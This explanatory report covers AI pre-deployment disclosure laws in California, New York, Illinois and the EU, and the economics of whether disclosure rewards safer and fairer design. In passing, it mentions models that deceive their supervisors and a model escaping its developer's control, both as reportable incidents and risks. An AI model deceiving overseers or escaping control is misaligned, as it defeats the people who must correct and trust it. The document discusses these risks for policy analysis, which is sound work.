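# Pre-Deployment Safety and Fairness Disclosure for AI Models: How It Changes Developers' Incentives

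## What developers must disclose before releasing a model

Pre-deployment disclosure means publishing information about an AI model's risks, tests and limits, or giving it to a regulator, at or before the model's release. Developers began doing this voluntarily. The European Union made parts of it compulsory in August 2025, and California followed in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that start to take effect on 1 January 2027. Such laws are called disclosure mandates.

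The new laws mostly concern safety and apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as those used in chatbots and coding agents. A smaller group of rules concerns fairness, meaning whether a system works equally well for different groups of people. Both kinds of rules require companies to describe their products, in the hope that this will make the companies more careful.

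### Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

The model card is the oldest of the documents. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short sheet to accompany a trained model, listing its intended uses, the data behind it and its measured performance. Fairness was a large part of the proposal, which called for disaggregated evaluation. This means reporting test results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide differences between them. Suppose a speech-recognition system gets 10% of words wrong overall. If a third of its users have an accent that was rare in the training recordings, the system may be getting 20% of their words wrong and 5% of everyone else's.

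A system card describes a whole product, including the filters and monitoring around the model, though developers use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely. A card for a leading model can run to more than a hundred pages. A safety framework is a company-wide policy in which the developer names the severe risks it will look for, the capability level at which it would become concerned, and the protections it would then put in place. Each model's card reports how that model measured up against the framework.

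Safety information in these documents includes the results of dangerous-capability tests and descriptions of safeguards. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or do it unaided. For example, testers might give the model virology problems or see how far it can break into a simulated company network. They often switch off the model's refusals first, to learn what it could do for someone who had got past them. Safeguards are meant to prevent misuse of these capabilities. They range from refusal training to security around the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy. Developers may also report incidents, such as a theft of weights or a model that deceived the people supervising it.

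Fairness information includes error rates by group and the results of bias tests. These tests typically change one detail of an input, such as the name on a job application, and check whether the output changes. Fairness information also includes the composition of the training data, such as whose voices, faces or medical records the model learned from.

### Disclosing, testing, meeting a standard and getting approval

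Arguments about AI law often run together four duties that ask quite different things of a company.

A duty to disclose requires a company to tell others what it knows or what it has done. A food manufacturer that prints the sugar content on the packet has complied, however much sugar the food contains. A testing mandate requires a company to run specified tests, even if no outsider sees the results. New York City's law on automated hiring tools combines both by requiring a yearly bias audit and the publication of a summary, but it sets no minimum score.

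A duty to meet a standard requires a product to achieve a certain result. Carmakers in the United States, for example, must build cars that meet federal crash standards, but they certify this themselves and can start selling without prior approval. A duty to obtain approval makes the company wait. A new medicine can't be sold until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it.

Lawmakers can combine these duties, and which duties a statute combines matters more than its name. If a law requires only disclosure, a developer that ran no tests may be able to comply by saying so. Disclosure also works only if someone acts on what it reveals, whereas a crash standard binds a carmaker even if no customer has heard of it. None of the laws described below requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

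### The laws as they stand in December 2026

The three American states use nearly the same definitions and much of the same wording. The EU regime is older, broader and more demanding. The table lists the main provisions. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training, which laws usually use to measure a model's size.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
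|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 for new models; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| **Covers** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations |
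| **Published** | Safety framework; a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted yearly audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| **Sent to a regulator** | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | Same, plus an ownership and contact statement | Same as New York | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, the safety framework and a report on each model |
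| **Timing of the model report** | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release | By the time of release, with limited exceptions |
| **Deadline for serious incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
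| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the report must give the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their own framework. A system card or model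 card that contains all this counts as the report.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

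SB 53 requires the public report when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Using a model only inside the company that made it does not require a public report, but large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides the portal where companies file these summaries confidentially. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

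New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment that became law only on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the body of the act with text close to California's. It also cut the fines, which had been up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones in the original version, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Some of the amended wording is slightly firmer than California's. The codified section, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item in its framework, while California's SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each item.

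New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Under the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026), the statement must contain only names, addresses, owners and points of contact, plus any further information the new state office decides to require. The provision is therefore less like an approval requirement than it first appears. The bill also lets the office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the state could expand its mandate without a new statute.

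Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act goes beyond the other two states' laws by requiring a yearly audit by an outside body (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could still pass.

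In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. The Senate-passed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not delay the release report, so developers will probably owe it from the start of 2027. That version also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify.

In all three states, only large frontier developers can be fined for a missing or misleading document. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still provide the basic release report, but it faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't.

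The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further than any of these. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate the risks. The act therefore mandates testing as well as disclosure for these models, and the duty to mitigate comes close to a standard.

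The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can meet the act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model arguing why the remaining risk is acceptable, and they commit not to go ahead if it is not. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Outsiders see less than they would in California, because the full report goes to the regulator and companies publish a summary only where it would help to assess or reduce the risks.

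The state laws may not last in their present form. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. CSIS still sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed.

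### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not define an adequate assessment, specify any required tests, or forbid the release of a model that performs badly. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* makes the main criticism that companies must describe what they are doing without having to prove that it works.

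Under the statute, a careless developer could publish a framework that checks whether each model can help with biological weapons by giving it 50 multiple-choice questions, and that treats any score below 90% as safe. If its next model scored 88%, and the company reported this accurately in a system card and released the model, it would have complied with the law, judging by the statute's text. If the model scored 95%, the consequences would depend on what the framework promised for that case, and the company could rewrite the framework as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

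Under California's law, a large developer must not only publish its framework but also "implement" and "comply with" it. A developer that breaks its framework can be penalized up to $1 million, as can one that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California has therefore made a voluntary promise enforceable while leaving its content to the company. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to put less in them.

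California's legislature had earlier passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm such as a mass-casualty weapon. It also had to take reasonable care over safeguards and record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. The developer could not release a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and an outside auditor had to check it.

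SB 1047 combined disclosure with a testing mandate and a loose standard. The bill defined no tests, so Stanford Law School overstates the case when it describes the bill as barring models that failed "defined safety tests". Each developer would have chosen its own procedure, but a court could have judged whether that choice showed reasonable care. Relevant factors included the rigor of the company's investigation and whether its safety protocol was worse than those of comparable developers. The multiple-choice test in the example above would have been hard to defend.

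The penalties were also different. A violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered by the bill's main definition, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to binding rules as such, and called for safety protocols and "clear and enforceable" consequences, based on better evidence. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops both the bar on release and the duty to carry out an assessment that an outsider could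 repeat.

Whether that was a sensible trade depends on what one wants the law to do. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. They argue that AI changes quickly, companies hold most of the expertise, and a standard written too early may lock in the wrong practice. They think it is better to let developers design their own methods, require them to show their evidence, and have government bodies check the claims. Stanford Law School judges the same law by whether it would stop a catastrophe and finds it inadequate. Both can be right, because a law can produce useful information for the next legislature and still do little to restrain a model released next month. But the Carnegie defense depends on those checks, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to repeat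 a test or review an assessment before release.

### How little these laws cover fairness

None of the three state laws requires a developer to report error rates by group or test for bias. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes these problems. A model that wrongly marked down job applicants of one ethnicity at a thousand companies could do a great deal of damage, but the harm would be spread across many small decisions and would fit none of the listed forms. The closest thing to fairness information in the release report is the list of supported languages, and a developer can list a language without disclosing how well the model works in it. SB 53 uses the word "equitable" in the part about a proposed public computing cluster rather than in its disclosure rules.

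Disclosure rules cover data composition slightly better. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and the EU requires a public summary of training content. The EU's technical documentation must also cover methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, where applicable, but developers provide that document to regulators on request, and the public has no right to see it.

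The mandates that do cover fairness, such as New York City's hiring law and a 2024 federal rule on health software, apply to particular uses. They can also put the duty on a company other than the developer. When an employer in New York City screens applicants with a tool built on a general-purpose model, the employer is responsible for meeting the city's audit requirement, though it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

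### What a duty to disclose might change

The California legislature states in the opening findings of SB 53 that a transparent "evidence environment" lets policymakers align incentives, and that public reporting can advance accountability and competition. It also concedes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently or in enough detail.

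That concession makes the law's effect hard to predict. A company that already had a framework and issued a system card with each model could meet much of SB 53 by continuing its existing practices and having its lawyers review the drafts. But having to publish, and facing a fine for misleading statements, could also lead it to run a test it would otherwise have skipped or hold back a model until the results improved. The published documents might look much the same in either case, so it could be hard to tell from them whether a disclosure requirement changes what developers do or only what they write.

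## How disclosure can reward safer and fairer design

Suppose a company must publish how often its medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The figure can lead to a safer chatbot if a reader notices it, understands it and treats the company better or worse because of it. The company must also expect that reaction early enough to retrain the chatbot, and expect to gain more from retraining than it costs.

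The readers of a disclosure may include buyers, investors, regulators, judges, journalists, rivals and the developer's own engineers. Economists have analyzed the role of buyers in the most detail, starting from a market in which nobody discloses anything.

### Markets where buyers can't judge quality

The owner of a used car knows how often it breaks down, but a buyer doesn't. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars, showed that this difference in knowledge can destroy a market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average value of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less.

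In Akerlof's numerical example, converted into dollars, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, in equal numbers at every value, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every owner ought to sell. But if the going price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, more owners withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth only about $560 on average to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

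Unlike someone selling a used car, a developer can decide how safe to make its model, and Akerlof's argument applies to that decision too. When buyers judge by a group average, most of the return on good quality goes to the group rather than to the seller who supplied it. A developer that spends heavily on safety may slightly improve the reputation of AI products in general, which also benefits its careless competitors.

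### Why sellers might disclose without a law

Two economists argued in 1981 that good sellers could escape this trap on their own. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A seller with 100 apples says so and gets the top price. A seller with 99 must then say so too, or buyers will confuse his box with emptier ones. The same goes for 98, 97 and so on, until only the empty box has no label. Vague labels don't help. Buyers who read "at least six apples" conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

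This process is called unravelling. Grossman showed that it works even on a monopolist, because the pressure comes from suspicious buyers rather than from competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a customer with an attitude of "extreme skepticism", and noted that the listener could equally be a regulator deciding about a company.

Suppose five AI developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test that buyers care about. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume each scored the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. The other three now average 30, so the one with 50 publishes. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, so buyers can infer its score. Each developer also has a reason to improve, because buyers will credit it with whatever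 score it achieves.

If markets worked like this, a disclosure mandate would be redundant. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, doubt that they do, partly because companies have opposed such mandates. In 1976, American car dealers successfully lobbied to end federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars. The restaurant trade fought a requirement to display hygiene grades in Los Angeles in 1998, and hospitals opposed compulsory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. Sellers with nothing left to hide would have had little reason to spend money fighting these rules, although some may have just wanted to avoid the paperwork.

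### Where unravelling stops

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight conditions that the argument needs, including that disclosure costs nothing, sellers know the quality of their own products, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

Suppose that publishing a credible result costs each of the five developers as much as 25 points of reputation are worth. The developer with 90 still publishes. The other four then average 40, so the one with 70 gains 30 points by publishing and also publishes. The remaining three average 30. The developer with 50 would gain only 20 points, less than the cost, so it stays silent. *Communicating Quality* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2007) describes this as the usual finding in models with disclosure costs, where only the better sellers disclose.

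The cost of publishing also weakens the incentive to improve. Buyers now treat all three developers that don't publish as if they had scored 30, which is 20 points more than the worst of them earned. That developer could raise its score from 10 to 50 without any reward, because publishing is worth the cost only above 55.

Inattentive buyers cause a different failure. If they don't notice that a score is missing, they may keep assuming that a silent developer is average, and the developers with scores of 30 and 10 can keep them hidden indefinitely. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could choose whether to show information to another. The informed players revealed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many of the others trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.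 Someone who buys a bad writing assistant gets such feedback every day, but a company that buys access to a model with weak protection against bioweapons misuse may never get any.

Silence is also harder to interpret in AI than in the apple market, since it may mean only that the developer never ran the test. And many safety claims are hard to check. Grossman contrasts a statement that a box contains ten oranges, which anyone can verify, with a statement that a product will make the buyer happy. A claim of "robust safeguards" is closer to the second kind of statement, though a score on a named public test is fairly close to the first.

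Some information would hurt every seller. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even if some brands were less harmful than others. A developer whose model deceives its supervisors less often than rival models do might be similarly reluctant to advertise the fact, because many customers would learn from the ad that AI models sometimes deceive their supervisors.

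A mandate can get around several of these obstacles. It requires developers who would otherwise stay silent to disclose, and a common format makes their disclosures easier to compare, but a mandate can't make buyers care about them.

### What a redesign is worth

A developer's gain from visible safety depends on how much harm buyers expect without it. Suppose potential buyers value an AI product, ignoring its risks, at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1, and supplying it costs nothing. Each buyer expects *h* dollars of harm from using it. At a price *p*, only people who value the product at *p* + *h* or more will buy it. They make up a share 1 − *h* − *p* of potential buyers, so the developer earns *p*(1 − *h* − *p*) per potential buyer. The most profitable price is (1 − *h*)/2, which earns (1 − *h*)²/4.

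Suppose half the models on the market are safe and cause no harm, while the other half are risky and each cause expected harm of $0.80. Buyers who can't tell them apart expect the average harm, $0.40.

| What buyers know | Harm they expect | Best price | Share who buy | Profit per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model is safe | $0 | $0.50 | 50% | $0.25 |
| This model is risky | $0.80 | $0.10 | 10% | $0.01 |
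| Only the market average | $0.40 | $0.30 | 30% | $0.09 |

The developer of a risky model could redesign it to be safe at a cost of $0.10 per potential buyer. If buyers can see the risk, the redesign raises profit from $0.01 to $0.25, and the developer is $0.14 better off after paying for it. If the risk is hidden, the developer earns $0.09 with either design and would lose $0.10 by making the change.

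Developers who planned to build safe models face the same calculation. If safety costs them $0.10 and buyers can't see it, they save money by leaving it out. As more of them do so, buyers come to expect harm closer to $0.80, and every developer's profit falls towards $0.01. Each of these developers could have made $0.15, after paying for safety, if buyers could see it. Safe designs disappear from this market, as good cars do in Akerlof's.

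Disclosure can reward fairness in the same way when the people a product serves badly are customers. In the earlier speech-recognition example, a disaggregated evaluation lets speakers with an unfamiliar accent see the error rate that applies to them and buy something else. Since they make up a third of the market, the developer has a good reason to record more of their speech. This incentive is weaker for smaller groups. Dranove and Jin cite research on health insurance which found that a simple average of customers' ratings encourages sellers to please the majority and neglect features that are costly and matter to few. For example, an insurer might improve preventive services, which most members use, and spend little on cancer care.

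### Do buyers use the information?

The calculation assumes that buyers respond correctly to what they see. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each correct answer earned about ten cents. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

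The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and what participants could find out about them. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the bad ones. Real models can similarly do well on a benchmark and badly in use. Full disclosure added a rating of data quality, which identified every bad system. The researchers tested full disclosure only when nine systems were bad, with 30 people. Each of the other six groups had 50.

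Partial disclosure helped when bad systems were not too common. When three of the ten systems were bad, it raised participants' earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions, a little more than the value of one extra correct answer. The gain fell to about 24 coins with six bad systems and to 8 with nine, and the 8-coin gain could have been chance. When participants saw the scores, they did not use AI more often, but they chose better systems when they used it.

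The falling share of good systems among those with high accuracy scores explains much of the decline. In the market with three bad systems, eight of the ten systems had a high score, and seven of those eight were good. In the market with nine bad systems, four had a high score, and only one of those four was good. Participants who trusted the score in the second market would usually have done worse than if they had answered alone. Yet across the groups with no disclosure or partial disclosure, people in that market still handed over about a third of their decisions to the AI systems.

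Full disclosure raised earnings in the worst market by about 91 coins per ten decisions, equivalent to three extra correct answers. Participants could pick out an AI system that was right nine times in ten, but they still gave only 58% of their decisions to an AI system. They earned around a fifth less than they would have by always using the one that was right nine times in ten.

This evidence is about buyers, not developers. The systems were simulated and their prices fixed, so no company could lose sales, cut its price or redesign anything. Still, the results suggest that a developer in such a market would gain by raising its accuracy score, even if the system became no better in use, because participants rewarded systems with high scores. Participants also lost their own coins when they chose badly, which gave them a reason to care about safety.

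### Does the reward reach the model's developer?

Many people use a frontier model through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. The agency is the developer's customer, and it suffers first if the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement mathematically. One developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Several companies then negotiate access fees with it, add their own safety training and compete for consumers. Accidents cost these companies money, while the developer benefits from safety only through the higher fee it can negotiate for a safer model.

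Tsoy found that the provider may spend less on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its spending creates. Suppose the provider captures half of that value, and the benefit of safety data grows with the square root of the amount, so quadrupling the data doubles the benefit. If the provider charges a subscription fee and the companies do some safety training themselves, the model's equations imply that the provider buys only about a quarter of the ideal amount of data. The companies would gain as a group by paying for more, but one-to-one bargaining doesn't lead them to do so.

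Disclosure would not fix this shortfall, which arises in Tsoy's model even though the companies already know how much the provider has invested. In the model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement.

Competition among the companies that build on the AI model has the opposite effect. They tend to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. If the provider does all the safety training, strong competition among its customers can offset the provider's incentive to underinvest. Tsoy's model covers frequent, smaller failures, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, for which a business customer has an obvious reason to demand something better. It does not cover catastrophic risks.

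### Harm to people who are not the customer

Buyers put much less pressure on a developer when other people suffer most of the harm. If buyers of the earlier risky model bear only $0.20 of the $0.80 of harm it causes, they will pay more for it even with full disclosure, and its profit rises from $0.01 to $0.16. A safe model still earns $0.25, so the redesign would add only $0.09 to profit before its $0.10 cost and is no longer worth making.

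The redesign would still be worth doing for society. At the developer's best price, 40% of potential buyers use the risky model, and each use imposes $0.60 of harm on others, so the harm averages $0.24 per potential buyer. That is more than twice the cost of preventing it. With these numbers, buyers must bear at least 28% of the harm before disclosure makes the redesign profitable.

A buyer can avoid almost none of a model's catastrophic risk by choosing a different model. If a firm subscribes to a model for help with spreadsheets and a terrorist uses the same model to start a pandemic, the firm's staff may die like anyone else, and canceling the subscription would not have protected them. Their exposure depends on what the developer releases to everybody, which one customer's money hardly affects. A customer who has read and understood the whole system card could therefore reasonably pick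 the riskier model because it is better at spreadsheets.

Discrimination often has the same structure. When an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, the applicants it wrongly marks down are not the employer's customers or the developer's. The employer has a modest reason to care because it loses some good candidates. But if it has plenty of others, it may hardly notice, and may prefer a cheap, biased tool to a more expensive fair one. Publishing error rates by group lets the employer see the bias, but the employer still has little at stake.

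### Readers who can act for third parties

Regulators and courts can make the developer pay for harm that its customers ignore. In the example above, the redesign costs the developer only $0.01 more per potential buyer than it earns, so an expected fine or damages bill slightly above that would make the redesign worthwhile. Disclosure helps by providing evidence. If a company's own report shows that testers found a danger before release, the company will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Confidential reports, such as the summaries of internal-use risk that California collects, can serve the same purpose if the officials who read them have the power and staff to act.

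Disclosure can also lead to stricter law. Dranove and Jin report that Congress's 2000 requirement to disclose how readily cars roll over helped bring about minimum performance standards in 2005. A manufacturer that expects disclosure to lead to a standard has a reason to improve its design before the standard arrives.

Journalists can bring the contents of a document that few customers read to the attention of customers and politicians. Dranove and Jin mention two exposés: Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which damaged the Chevrolet Corvair, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the meatpacking industry, which contributed to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. System cards give reporters an easier starting point than Sinclair had. Milgrom showed that a seller will present the most favorable facts when a listener can absorb only a few, but a journalist who reads a hundred-page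 card can pick out the least favorable ones.

Investors respond more narrowly, to what a disclosure implies about a company's future returns. In another of Milgrom's models, good news about those returns raises the share price and bad news lowers it. A worrying test result is bad news if it points to lost sales, lawsuits or new regulation. A lawsuit may take years, but investors can penalize the developer sooner because shares can fall on the day the card appears. Investors add little pressure where no penalty is likely. If a harm will never lose the developer customers or lead to a court penalty, an investor who cares only about returns will prefer the company that saved money by skipping the redesign.

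The developer's employees are the first to react, because they run the tests, write up the results and approve the text. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe has a stronger case in a release meeting if the company must report the finding. Employees also know whether the report matches what they saw, which makes it riskier to write something misleading. These effects don't depend on many people reading the report, so a report that goes only to a regulator could have the same effect. They do depend on some employees putting safety ahead of a launch date, even when a successful launch would make their own shares more valuable. When those employees succeed, the company fixes the model before it publishes anything.

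## Whether a disclosure duty discourages testing

Employees can press for a repair only after someone has found the fault, and a company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test. Economists raised this objection to disclosure mandates decades before anyone proposed one for AI. If they are right, a mandate could produce reports that are honest but contain very little information.

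### Why a seller might choose ignorance

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied a seller who can test a product before selling it. They found that the seller tests and publishes the results if disclosure is voluntary, and might decline to test only if the law requires disclosure, a result they describe as paradoxical.

A disclosure duty can discourage testing because it changes what buyers infer from silence. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, and the seller can escape that suspicion only by testing and publishing. When disclosure is compulsory and sellers obey the law, anyone with a bad result has to publish it, so buyers can infer that a silent seller never tested. They then treat its product as average, and a seller that fears a bad result may prefer that to testing.

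Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked whether a disclosure mandate leaves the public better or worse off overall when testing costs money. In their model, each company is the only seller of its product and at first knows only how much harm the product might cause and how likely each level of harm is. It can pay for a test that reveals the harm exactly, and it can prove the result to buyers. Testing costs more for some companies than for others. Buyers know the same odds but can't see whether the company has tested. Under a mandate, the state can find this out at least some of the time, for example by making employees testify under oath. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that nobody can sue over the harm.

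Write *π*(*h*) for the company's profit when buyers expect harm *h*, and E for an average over the possible levels of harm. Under a mandate, the test is worth

E[*π*(*h*)] − *π*(E[*h*]),

which is the average profit after publishing whatever the test finds, minus the profit from an untested product that buyers treat as average. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is always positive, because a company that knows the risk can choose a better price. A company in their model would therefore always run a free test, even under a mandate, and only the cost of testing can put it off.

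Let *s* be the harm that buyers expect from a company that publishes nothing. Under voluntary disclosure, the company publishes any result that shows less harm than *s* and hides the rest. The test is then worth the average of *π*(*h*) − *π*(*s*) over all possible results, with hidden results counted as zero.

Polinsky and Shavell show that testing is always worth more to a company when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. A company with a bad result can hide it and earn more than it would by disclosing it. A company that doesn't test also earns less than it would under a mandate, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. More companies therefore test under voluntary disclosure, but the public may be better or worse off, since some of the results stay secret.

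### A test that costs five cents

The earlier pricing example can show how this works if the developer doesn't know which kind of model it has built. The model is equally likely to cause no harm or $0.80 of expected harm to each user, and the developer can find out which by running a test that costs $0.05 per potential buyer. As before, the developer earns $0.25 per potential buyer if buyers know the model is safe, $0.01 if they know it is risky, and $0.09 if they expect the average harm of $0.40.

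Under a mandate, a developer that tests must publish the result. The developer earns $0.25 half the time and $0.01 the other half, for an average of $0.13. A developer that doesn't test earns $0.09. Testing therefore raises average earnings by $0.04, which is less than the test costs, so nobody tests.

Under voluntary disclosure, suppose at first that no other developer tests, so buyers treat a silent developer as average. A developer that tests earns $0.25 if the result is good. If the result is bad, it stays silent and earns $0.09, the same as if it had not tested. Its average is $0.17, so the test is worth $0.08, which is more than it costs. Developers therefore start testing, and as more of them do, buyers think less of those that stay silent. Once all of them test, buyers infer that a silent developer had a bad result, and it earns only $0.01. A developer that skipped the test would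 also earn $0.01, while one that tested would average $0.13, so the test is now worth $0.12. The test is worth between $0.08 and $0.12 at every stage, always more than it costs, so all developers test. Buyers end up fully informed, because only developers with bad results stay silent.

The total gain is what buyers gain plus what the developer earns. At the developer's most profitable price, the values buyers place on the model, minus the harm they expect, are spread evenly between the price and twice the price. The average buyer therefore gains half the price, and the total gain is 1.5 times the developer's profit before testing costs. With no testing, the total is 1.5 × $0.09, or $0.135. With testing and full information, it is 1.5 × $0.13, or $0.195, minus $0.05 for the test, which leaves $0.145. By discouraging the test, the mandate lowers the total gain by $0.01 per potential buyer.

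If the law requires developers to run the test and publish the result, the total is again $0.145. Developers' profit after paying for the test falls from $0.09 to $0.08, and buyers gain $0.02.

The ranking depends heavily on the cost of the test:

| Cost of the test | Disclosure compulsory, test optional | Both voluntary | Both compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$0.03** | All test: $0.165 | All test: $0.165 | $0.165 |
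| **$0.05** | Nobody tests: $0.135 | All test: $0.145 | $0.145 |
| **$0.07** | Nobody tests: $0.135 | All test: $0.125 | $0.125 |

Better-informed purchases are worth $0.06 ($0.195 minus $0.135), so the mandate does harm only when the test costs between $0.04 and $0.06. If the test costs less than $0.04, developers run it under either rule. If it costs $0.07, developers under voluntary disclosure run it to escape suspicion, even though it costs more than it is worth. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found the same tendency in a different model, where companies never test too little and may test too much. Golding warned that such results are very sensitive to their assumptions.

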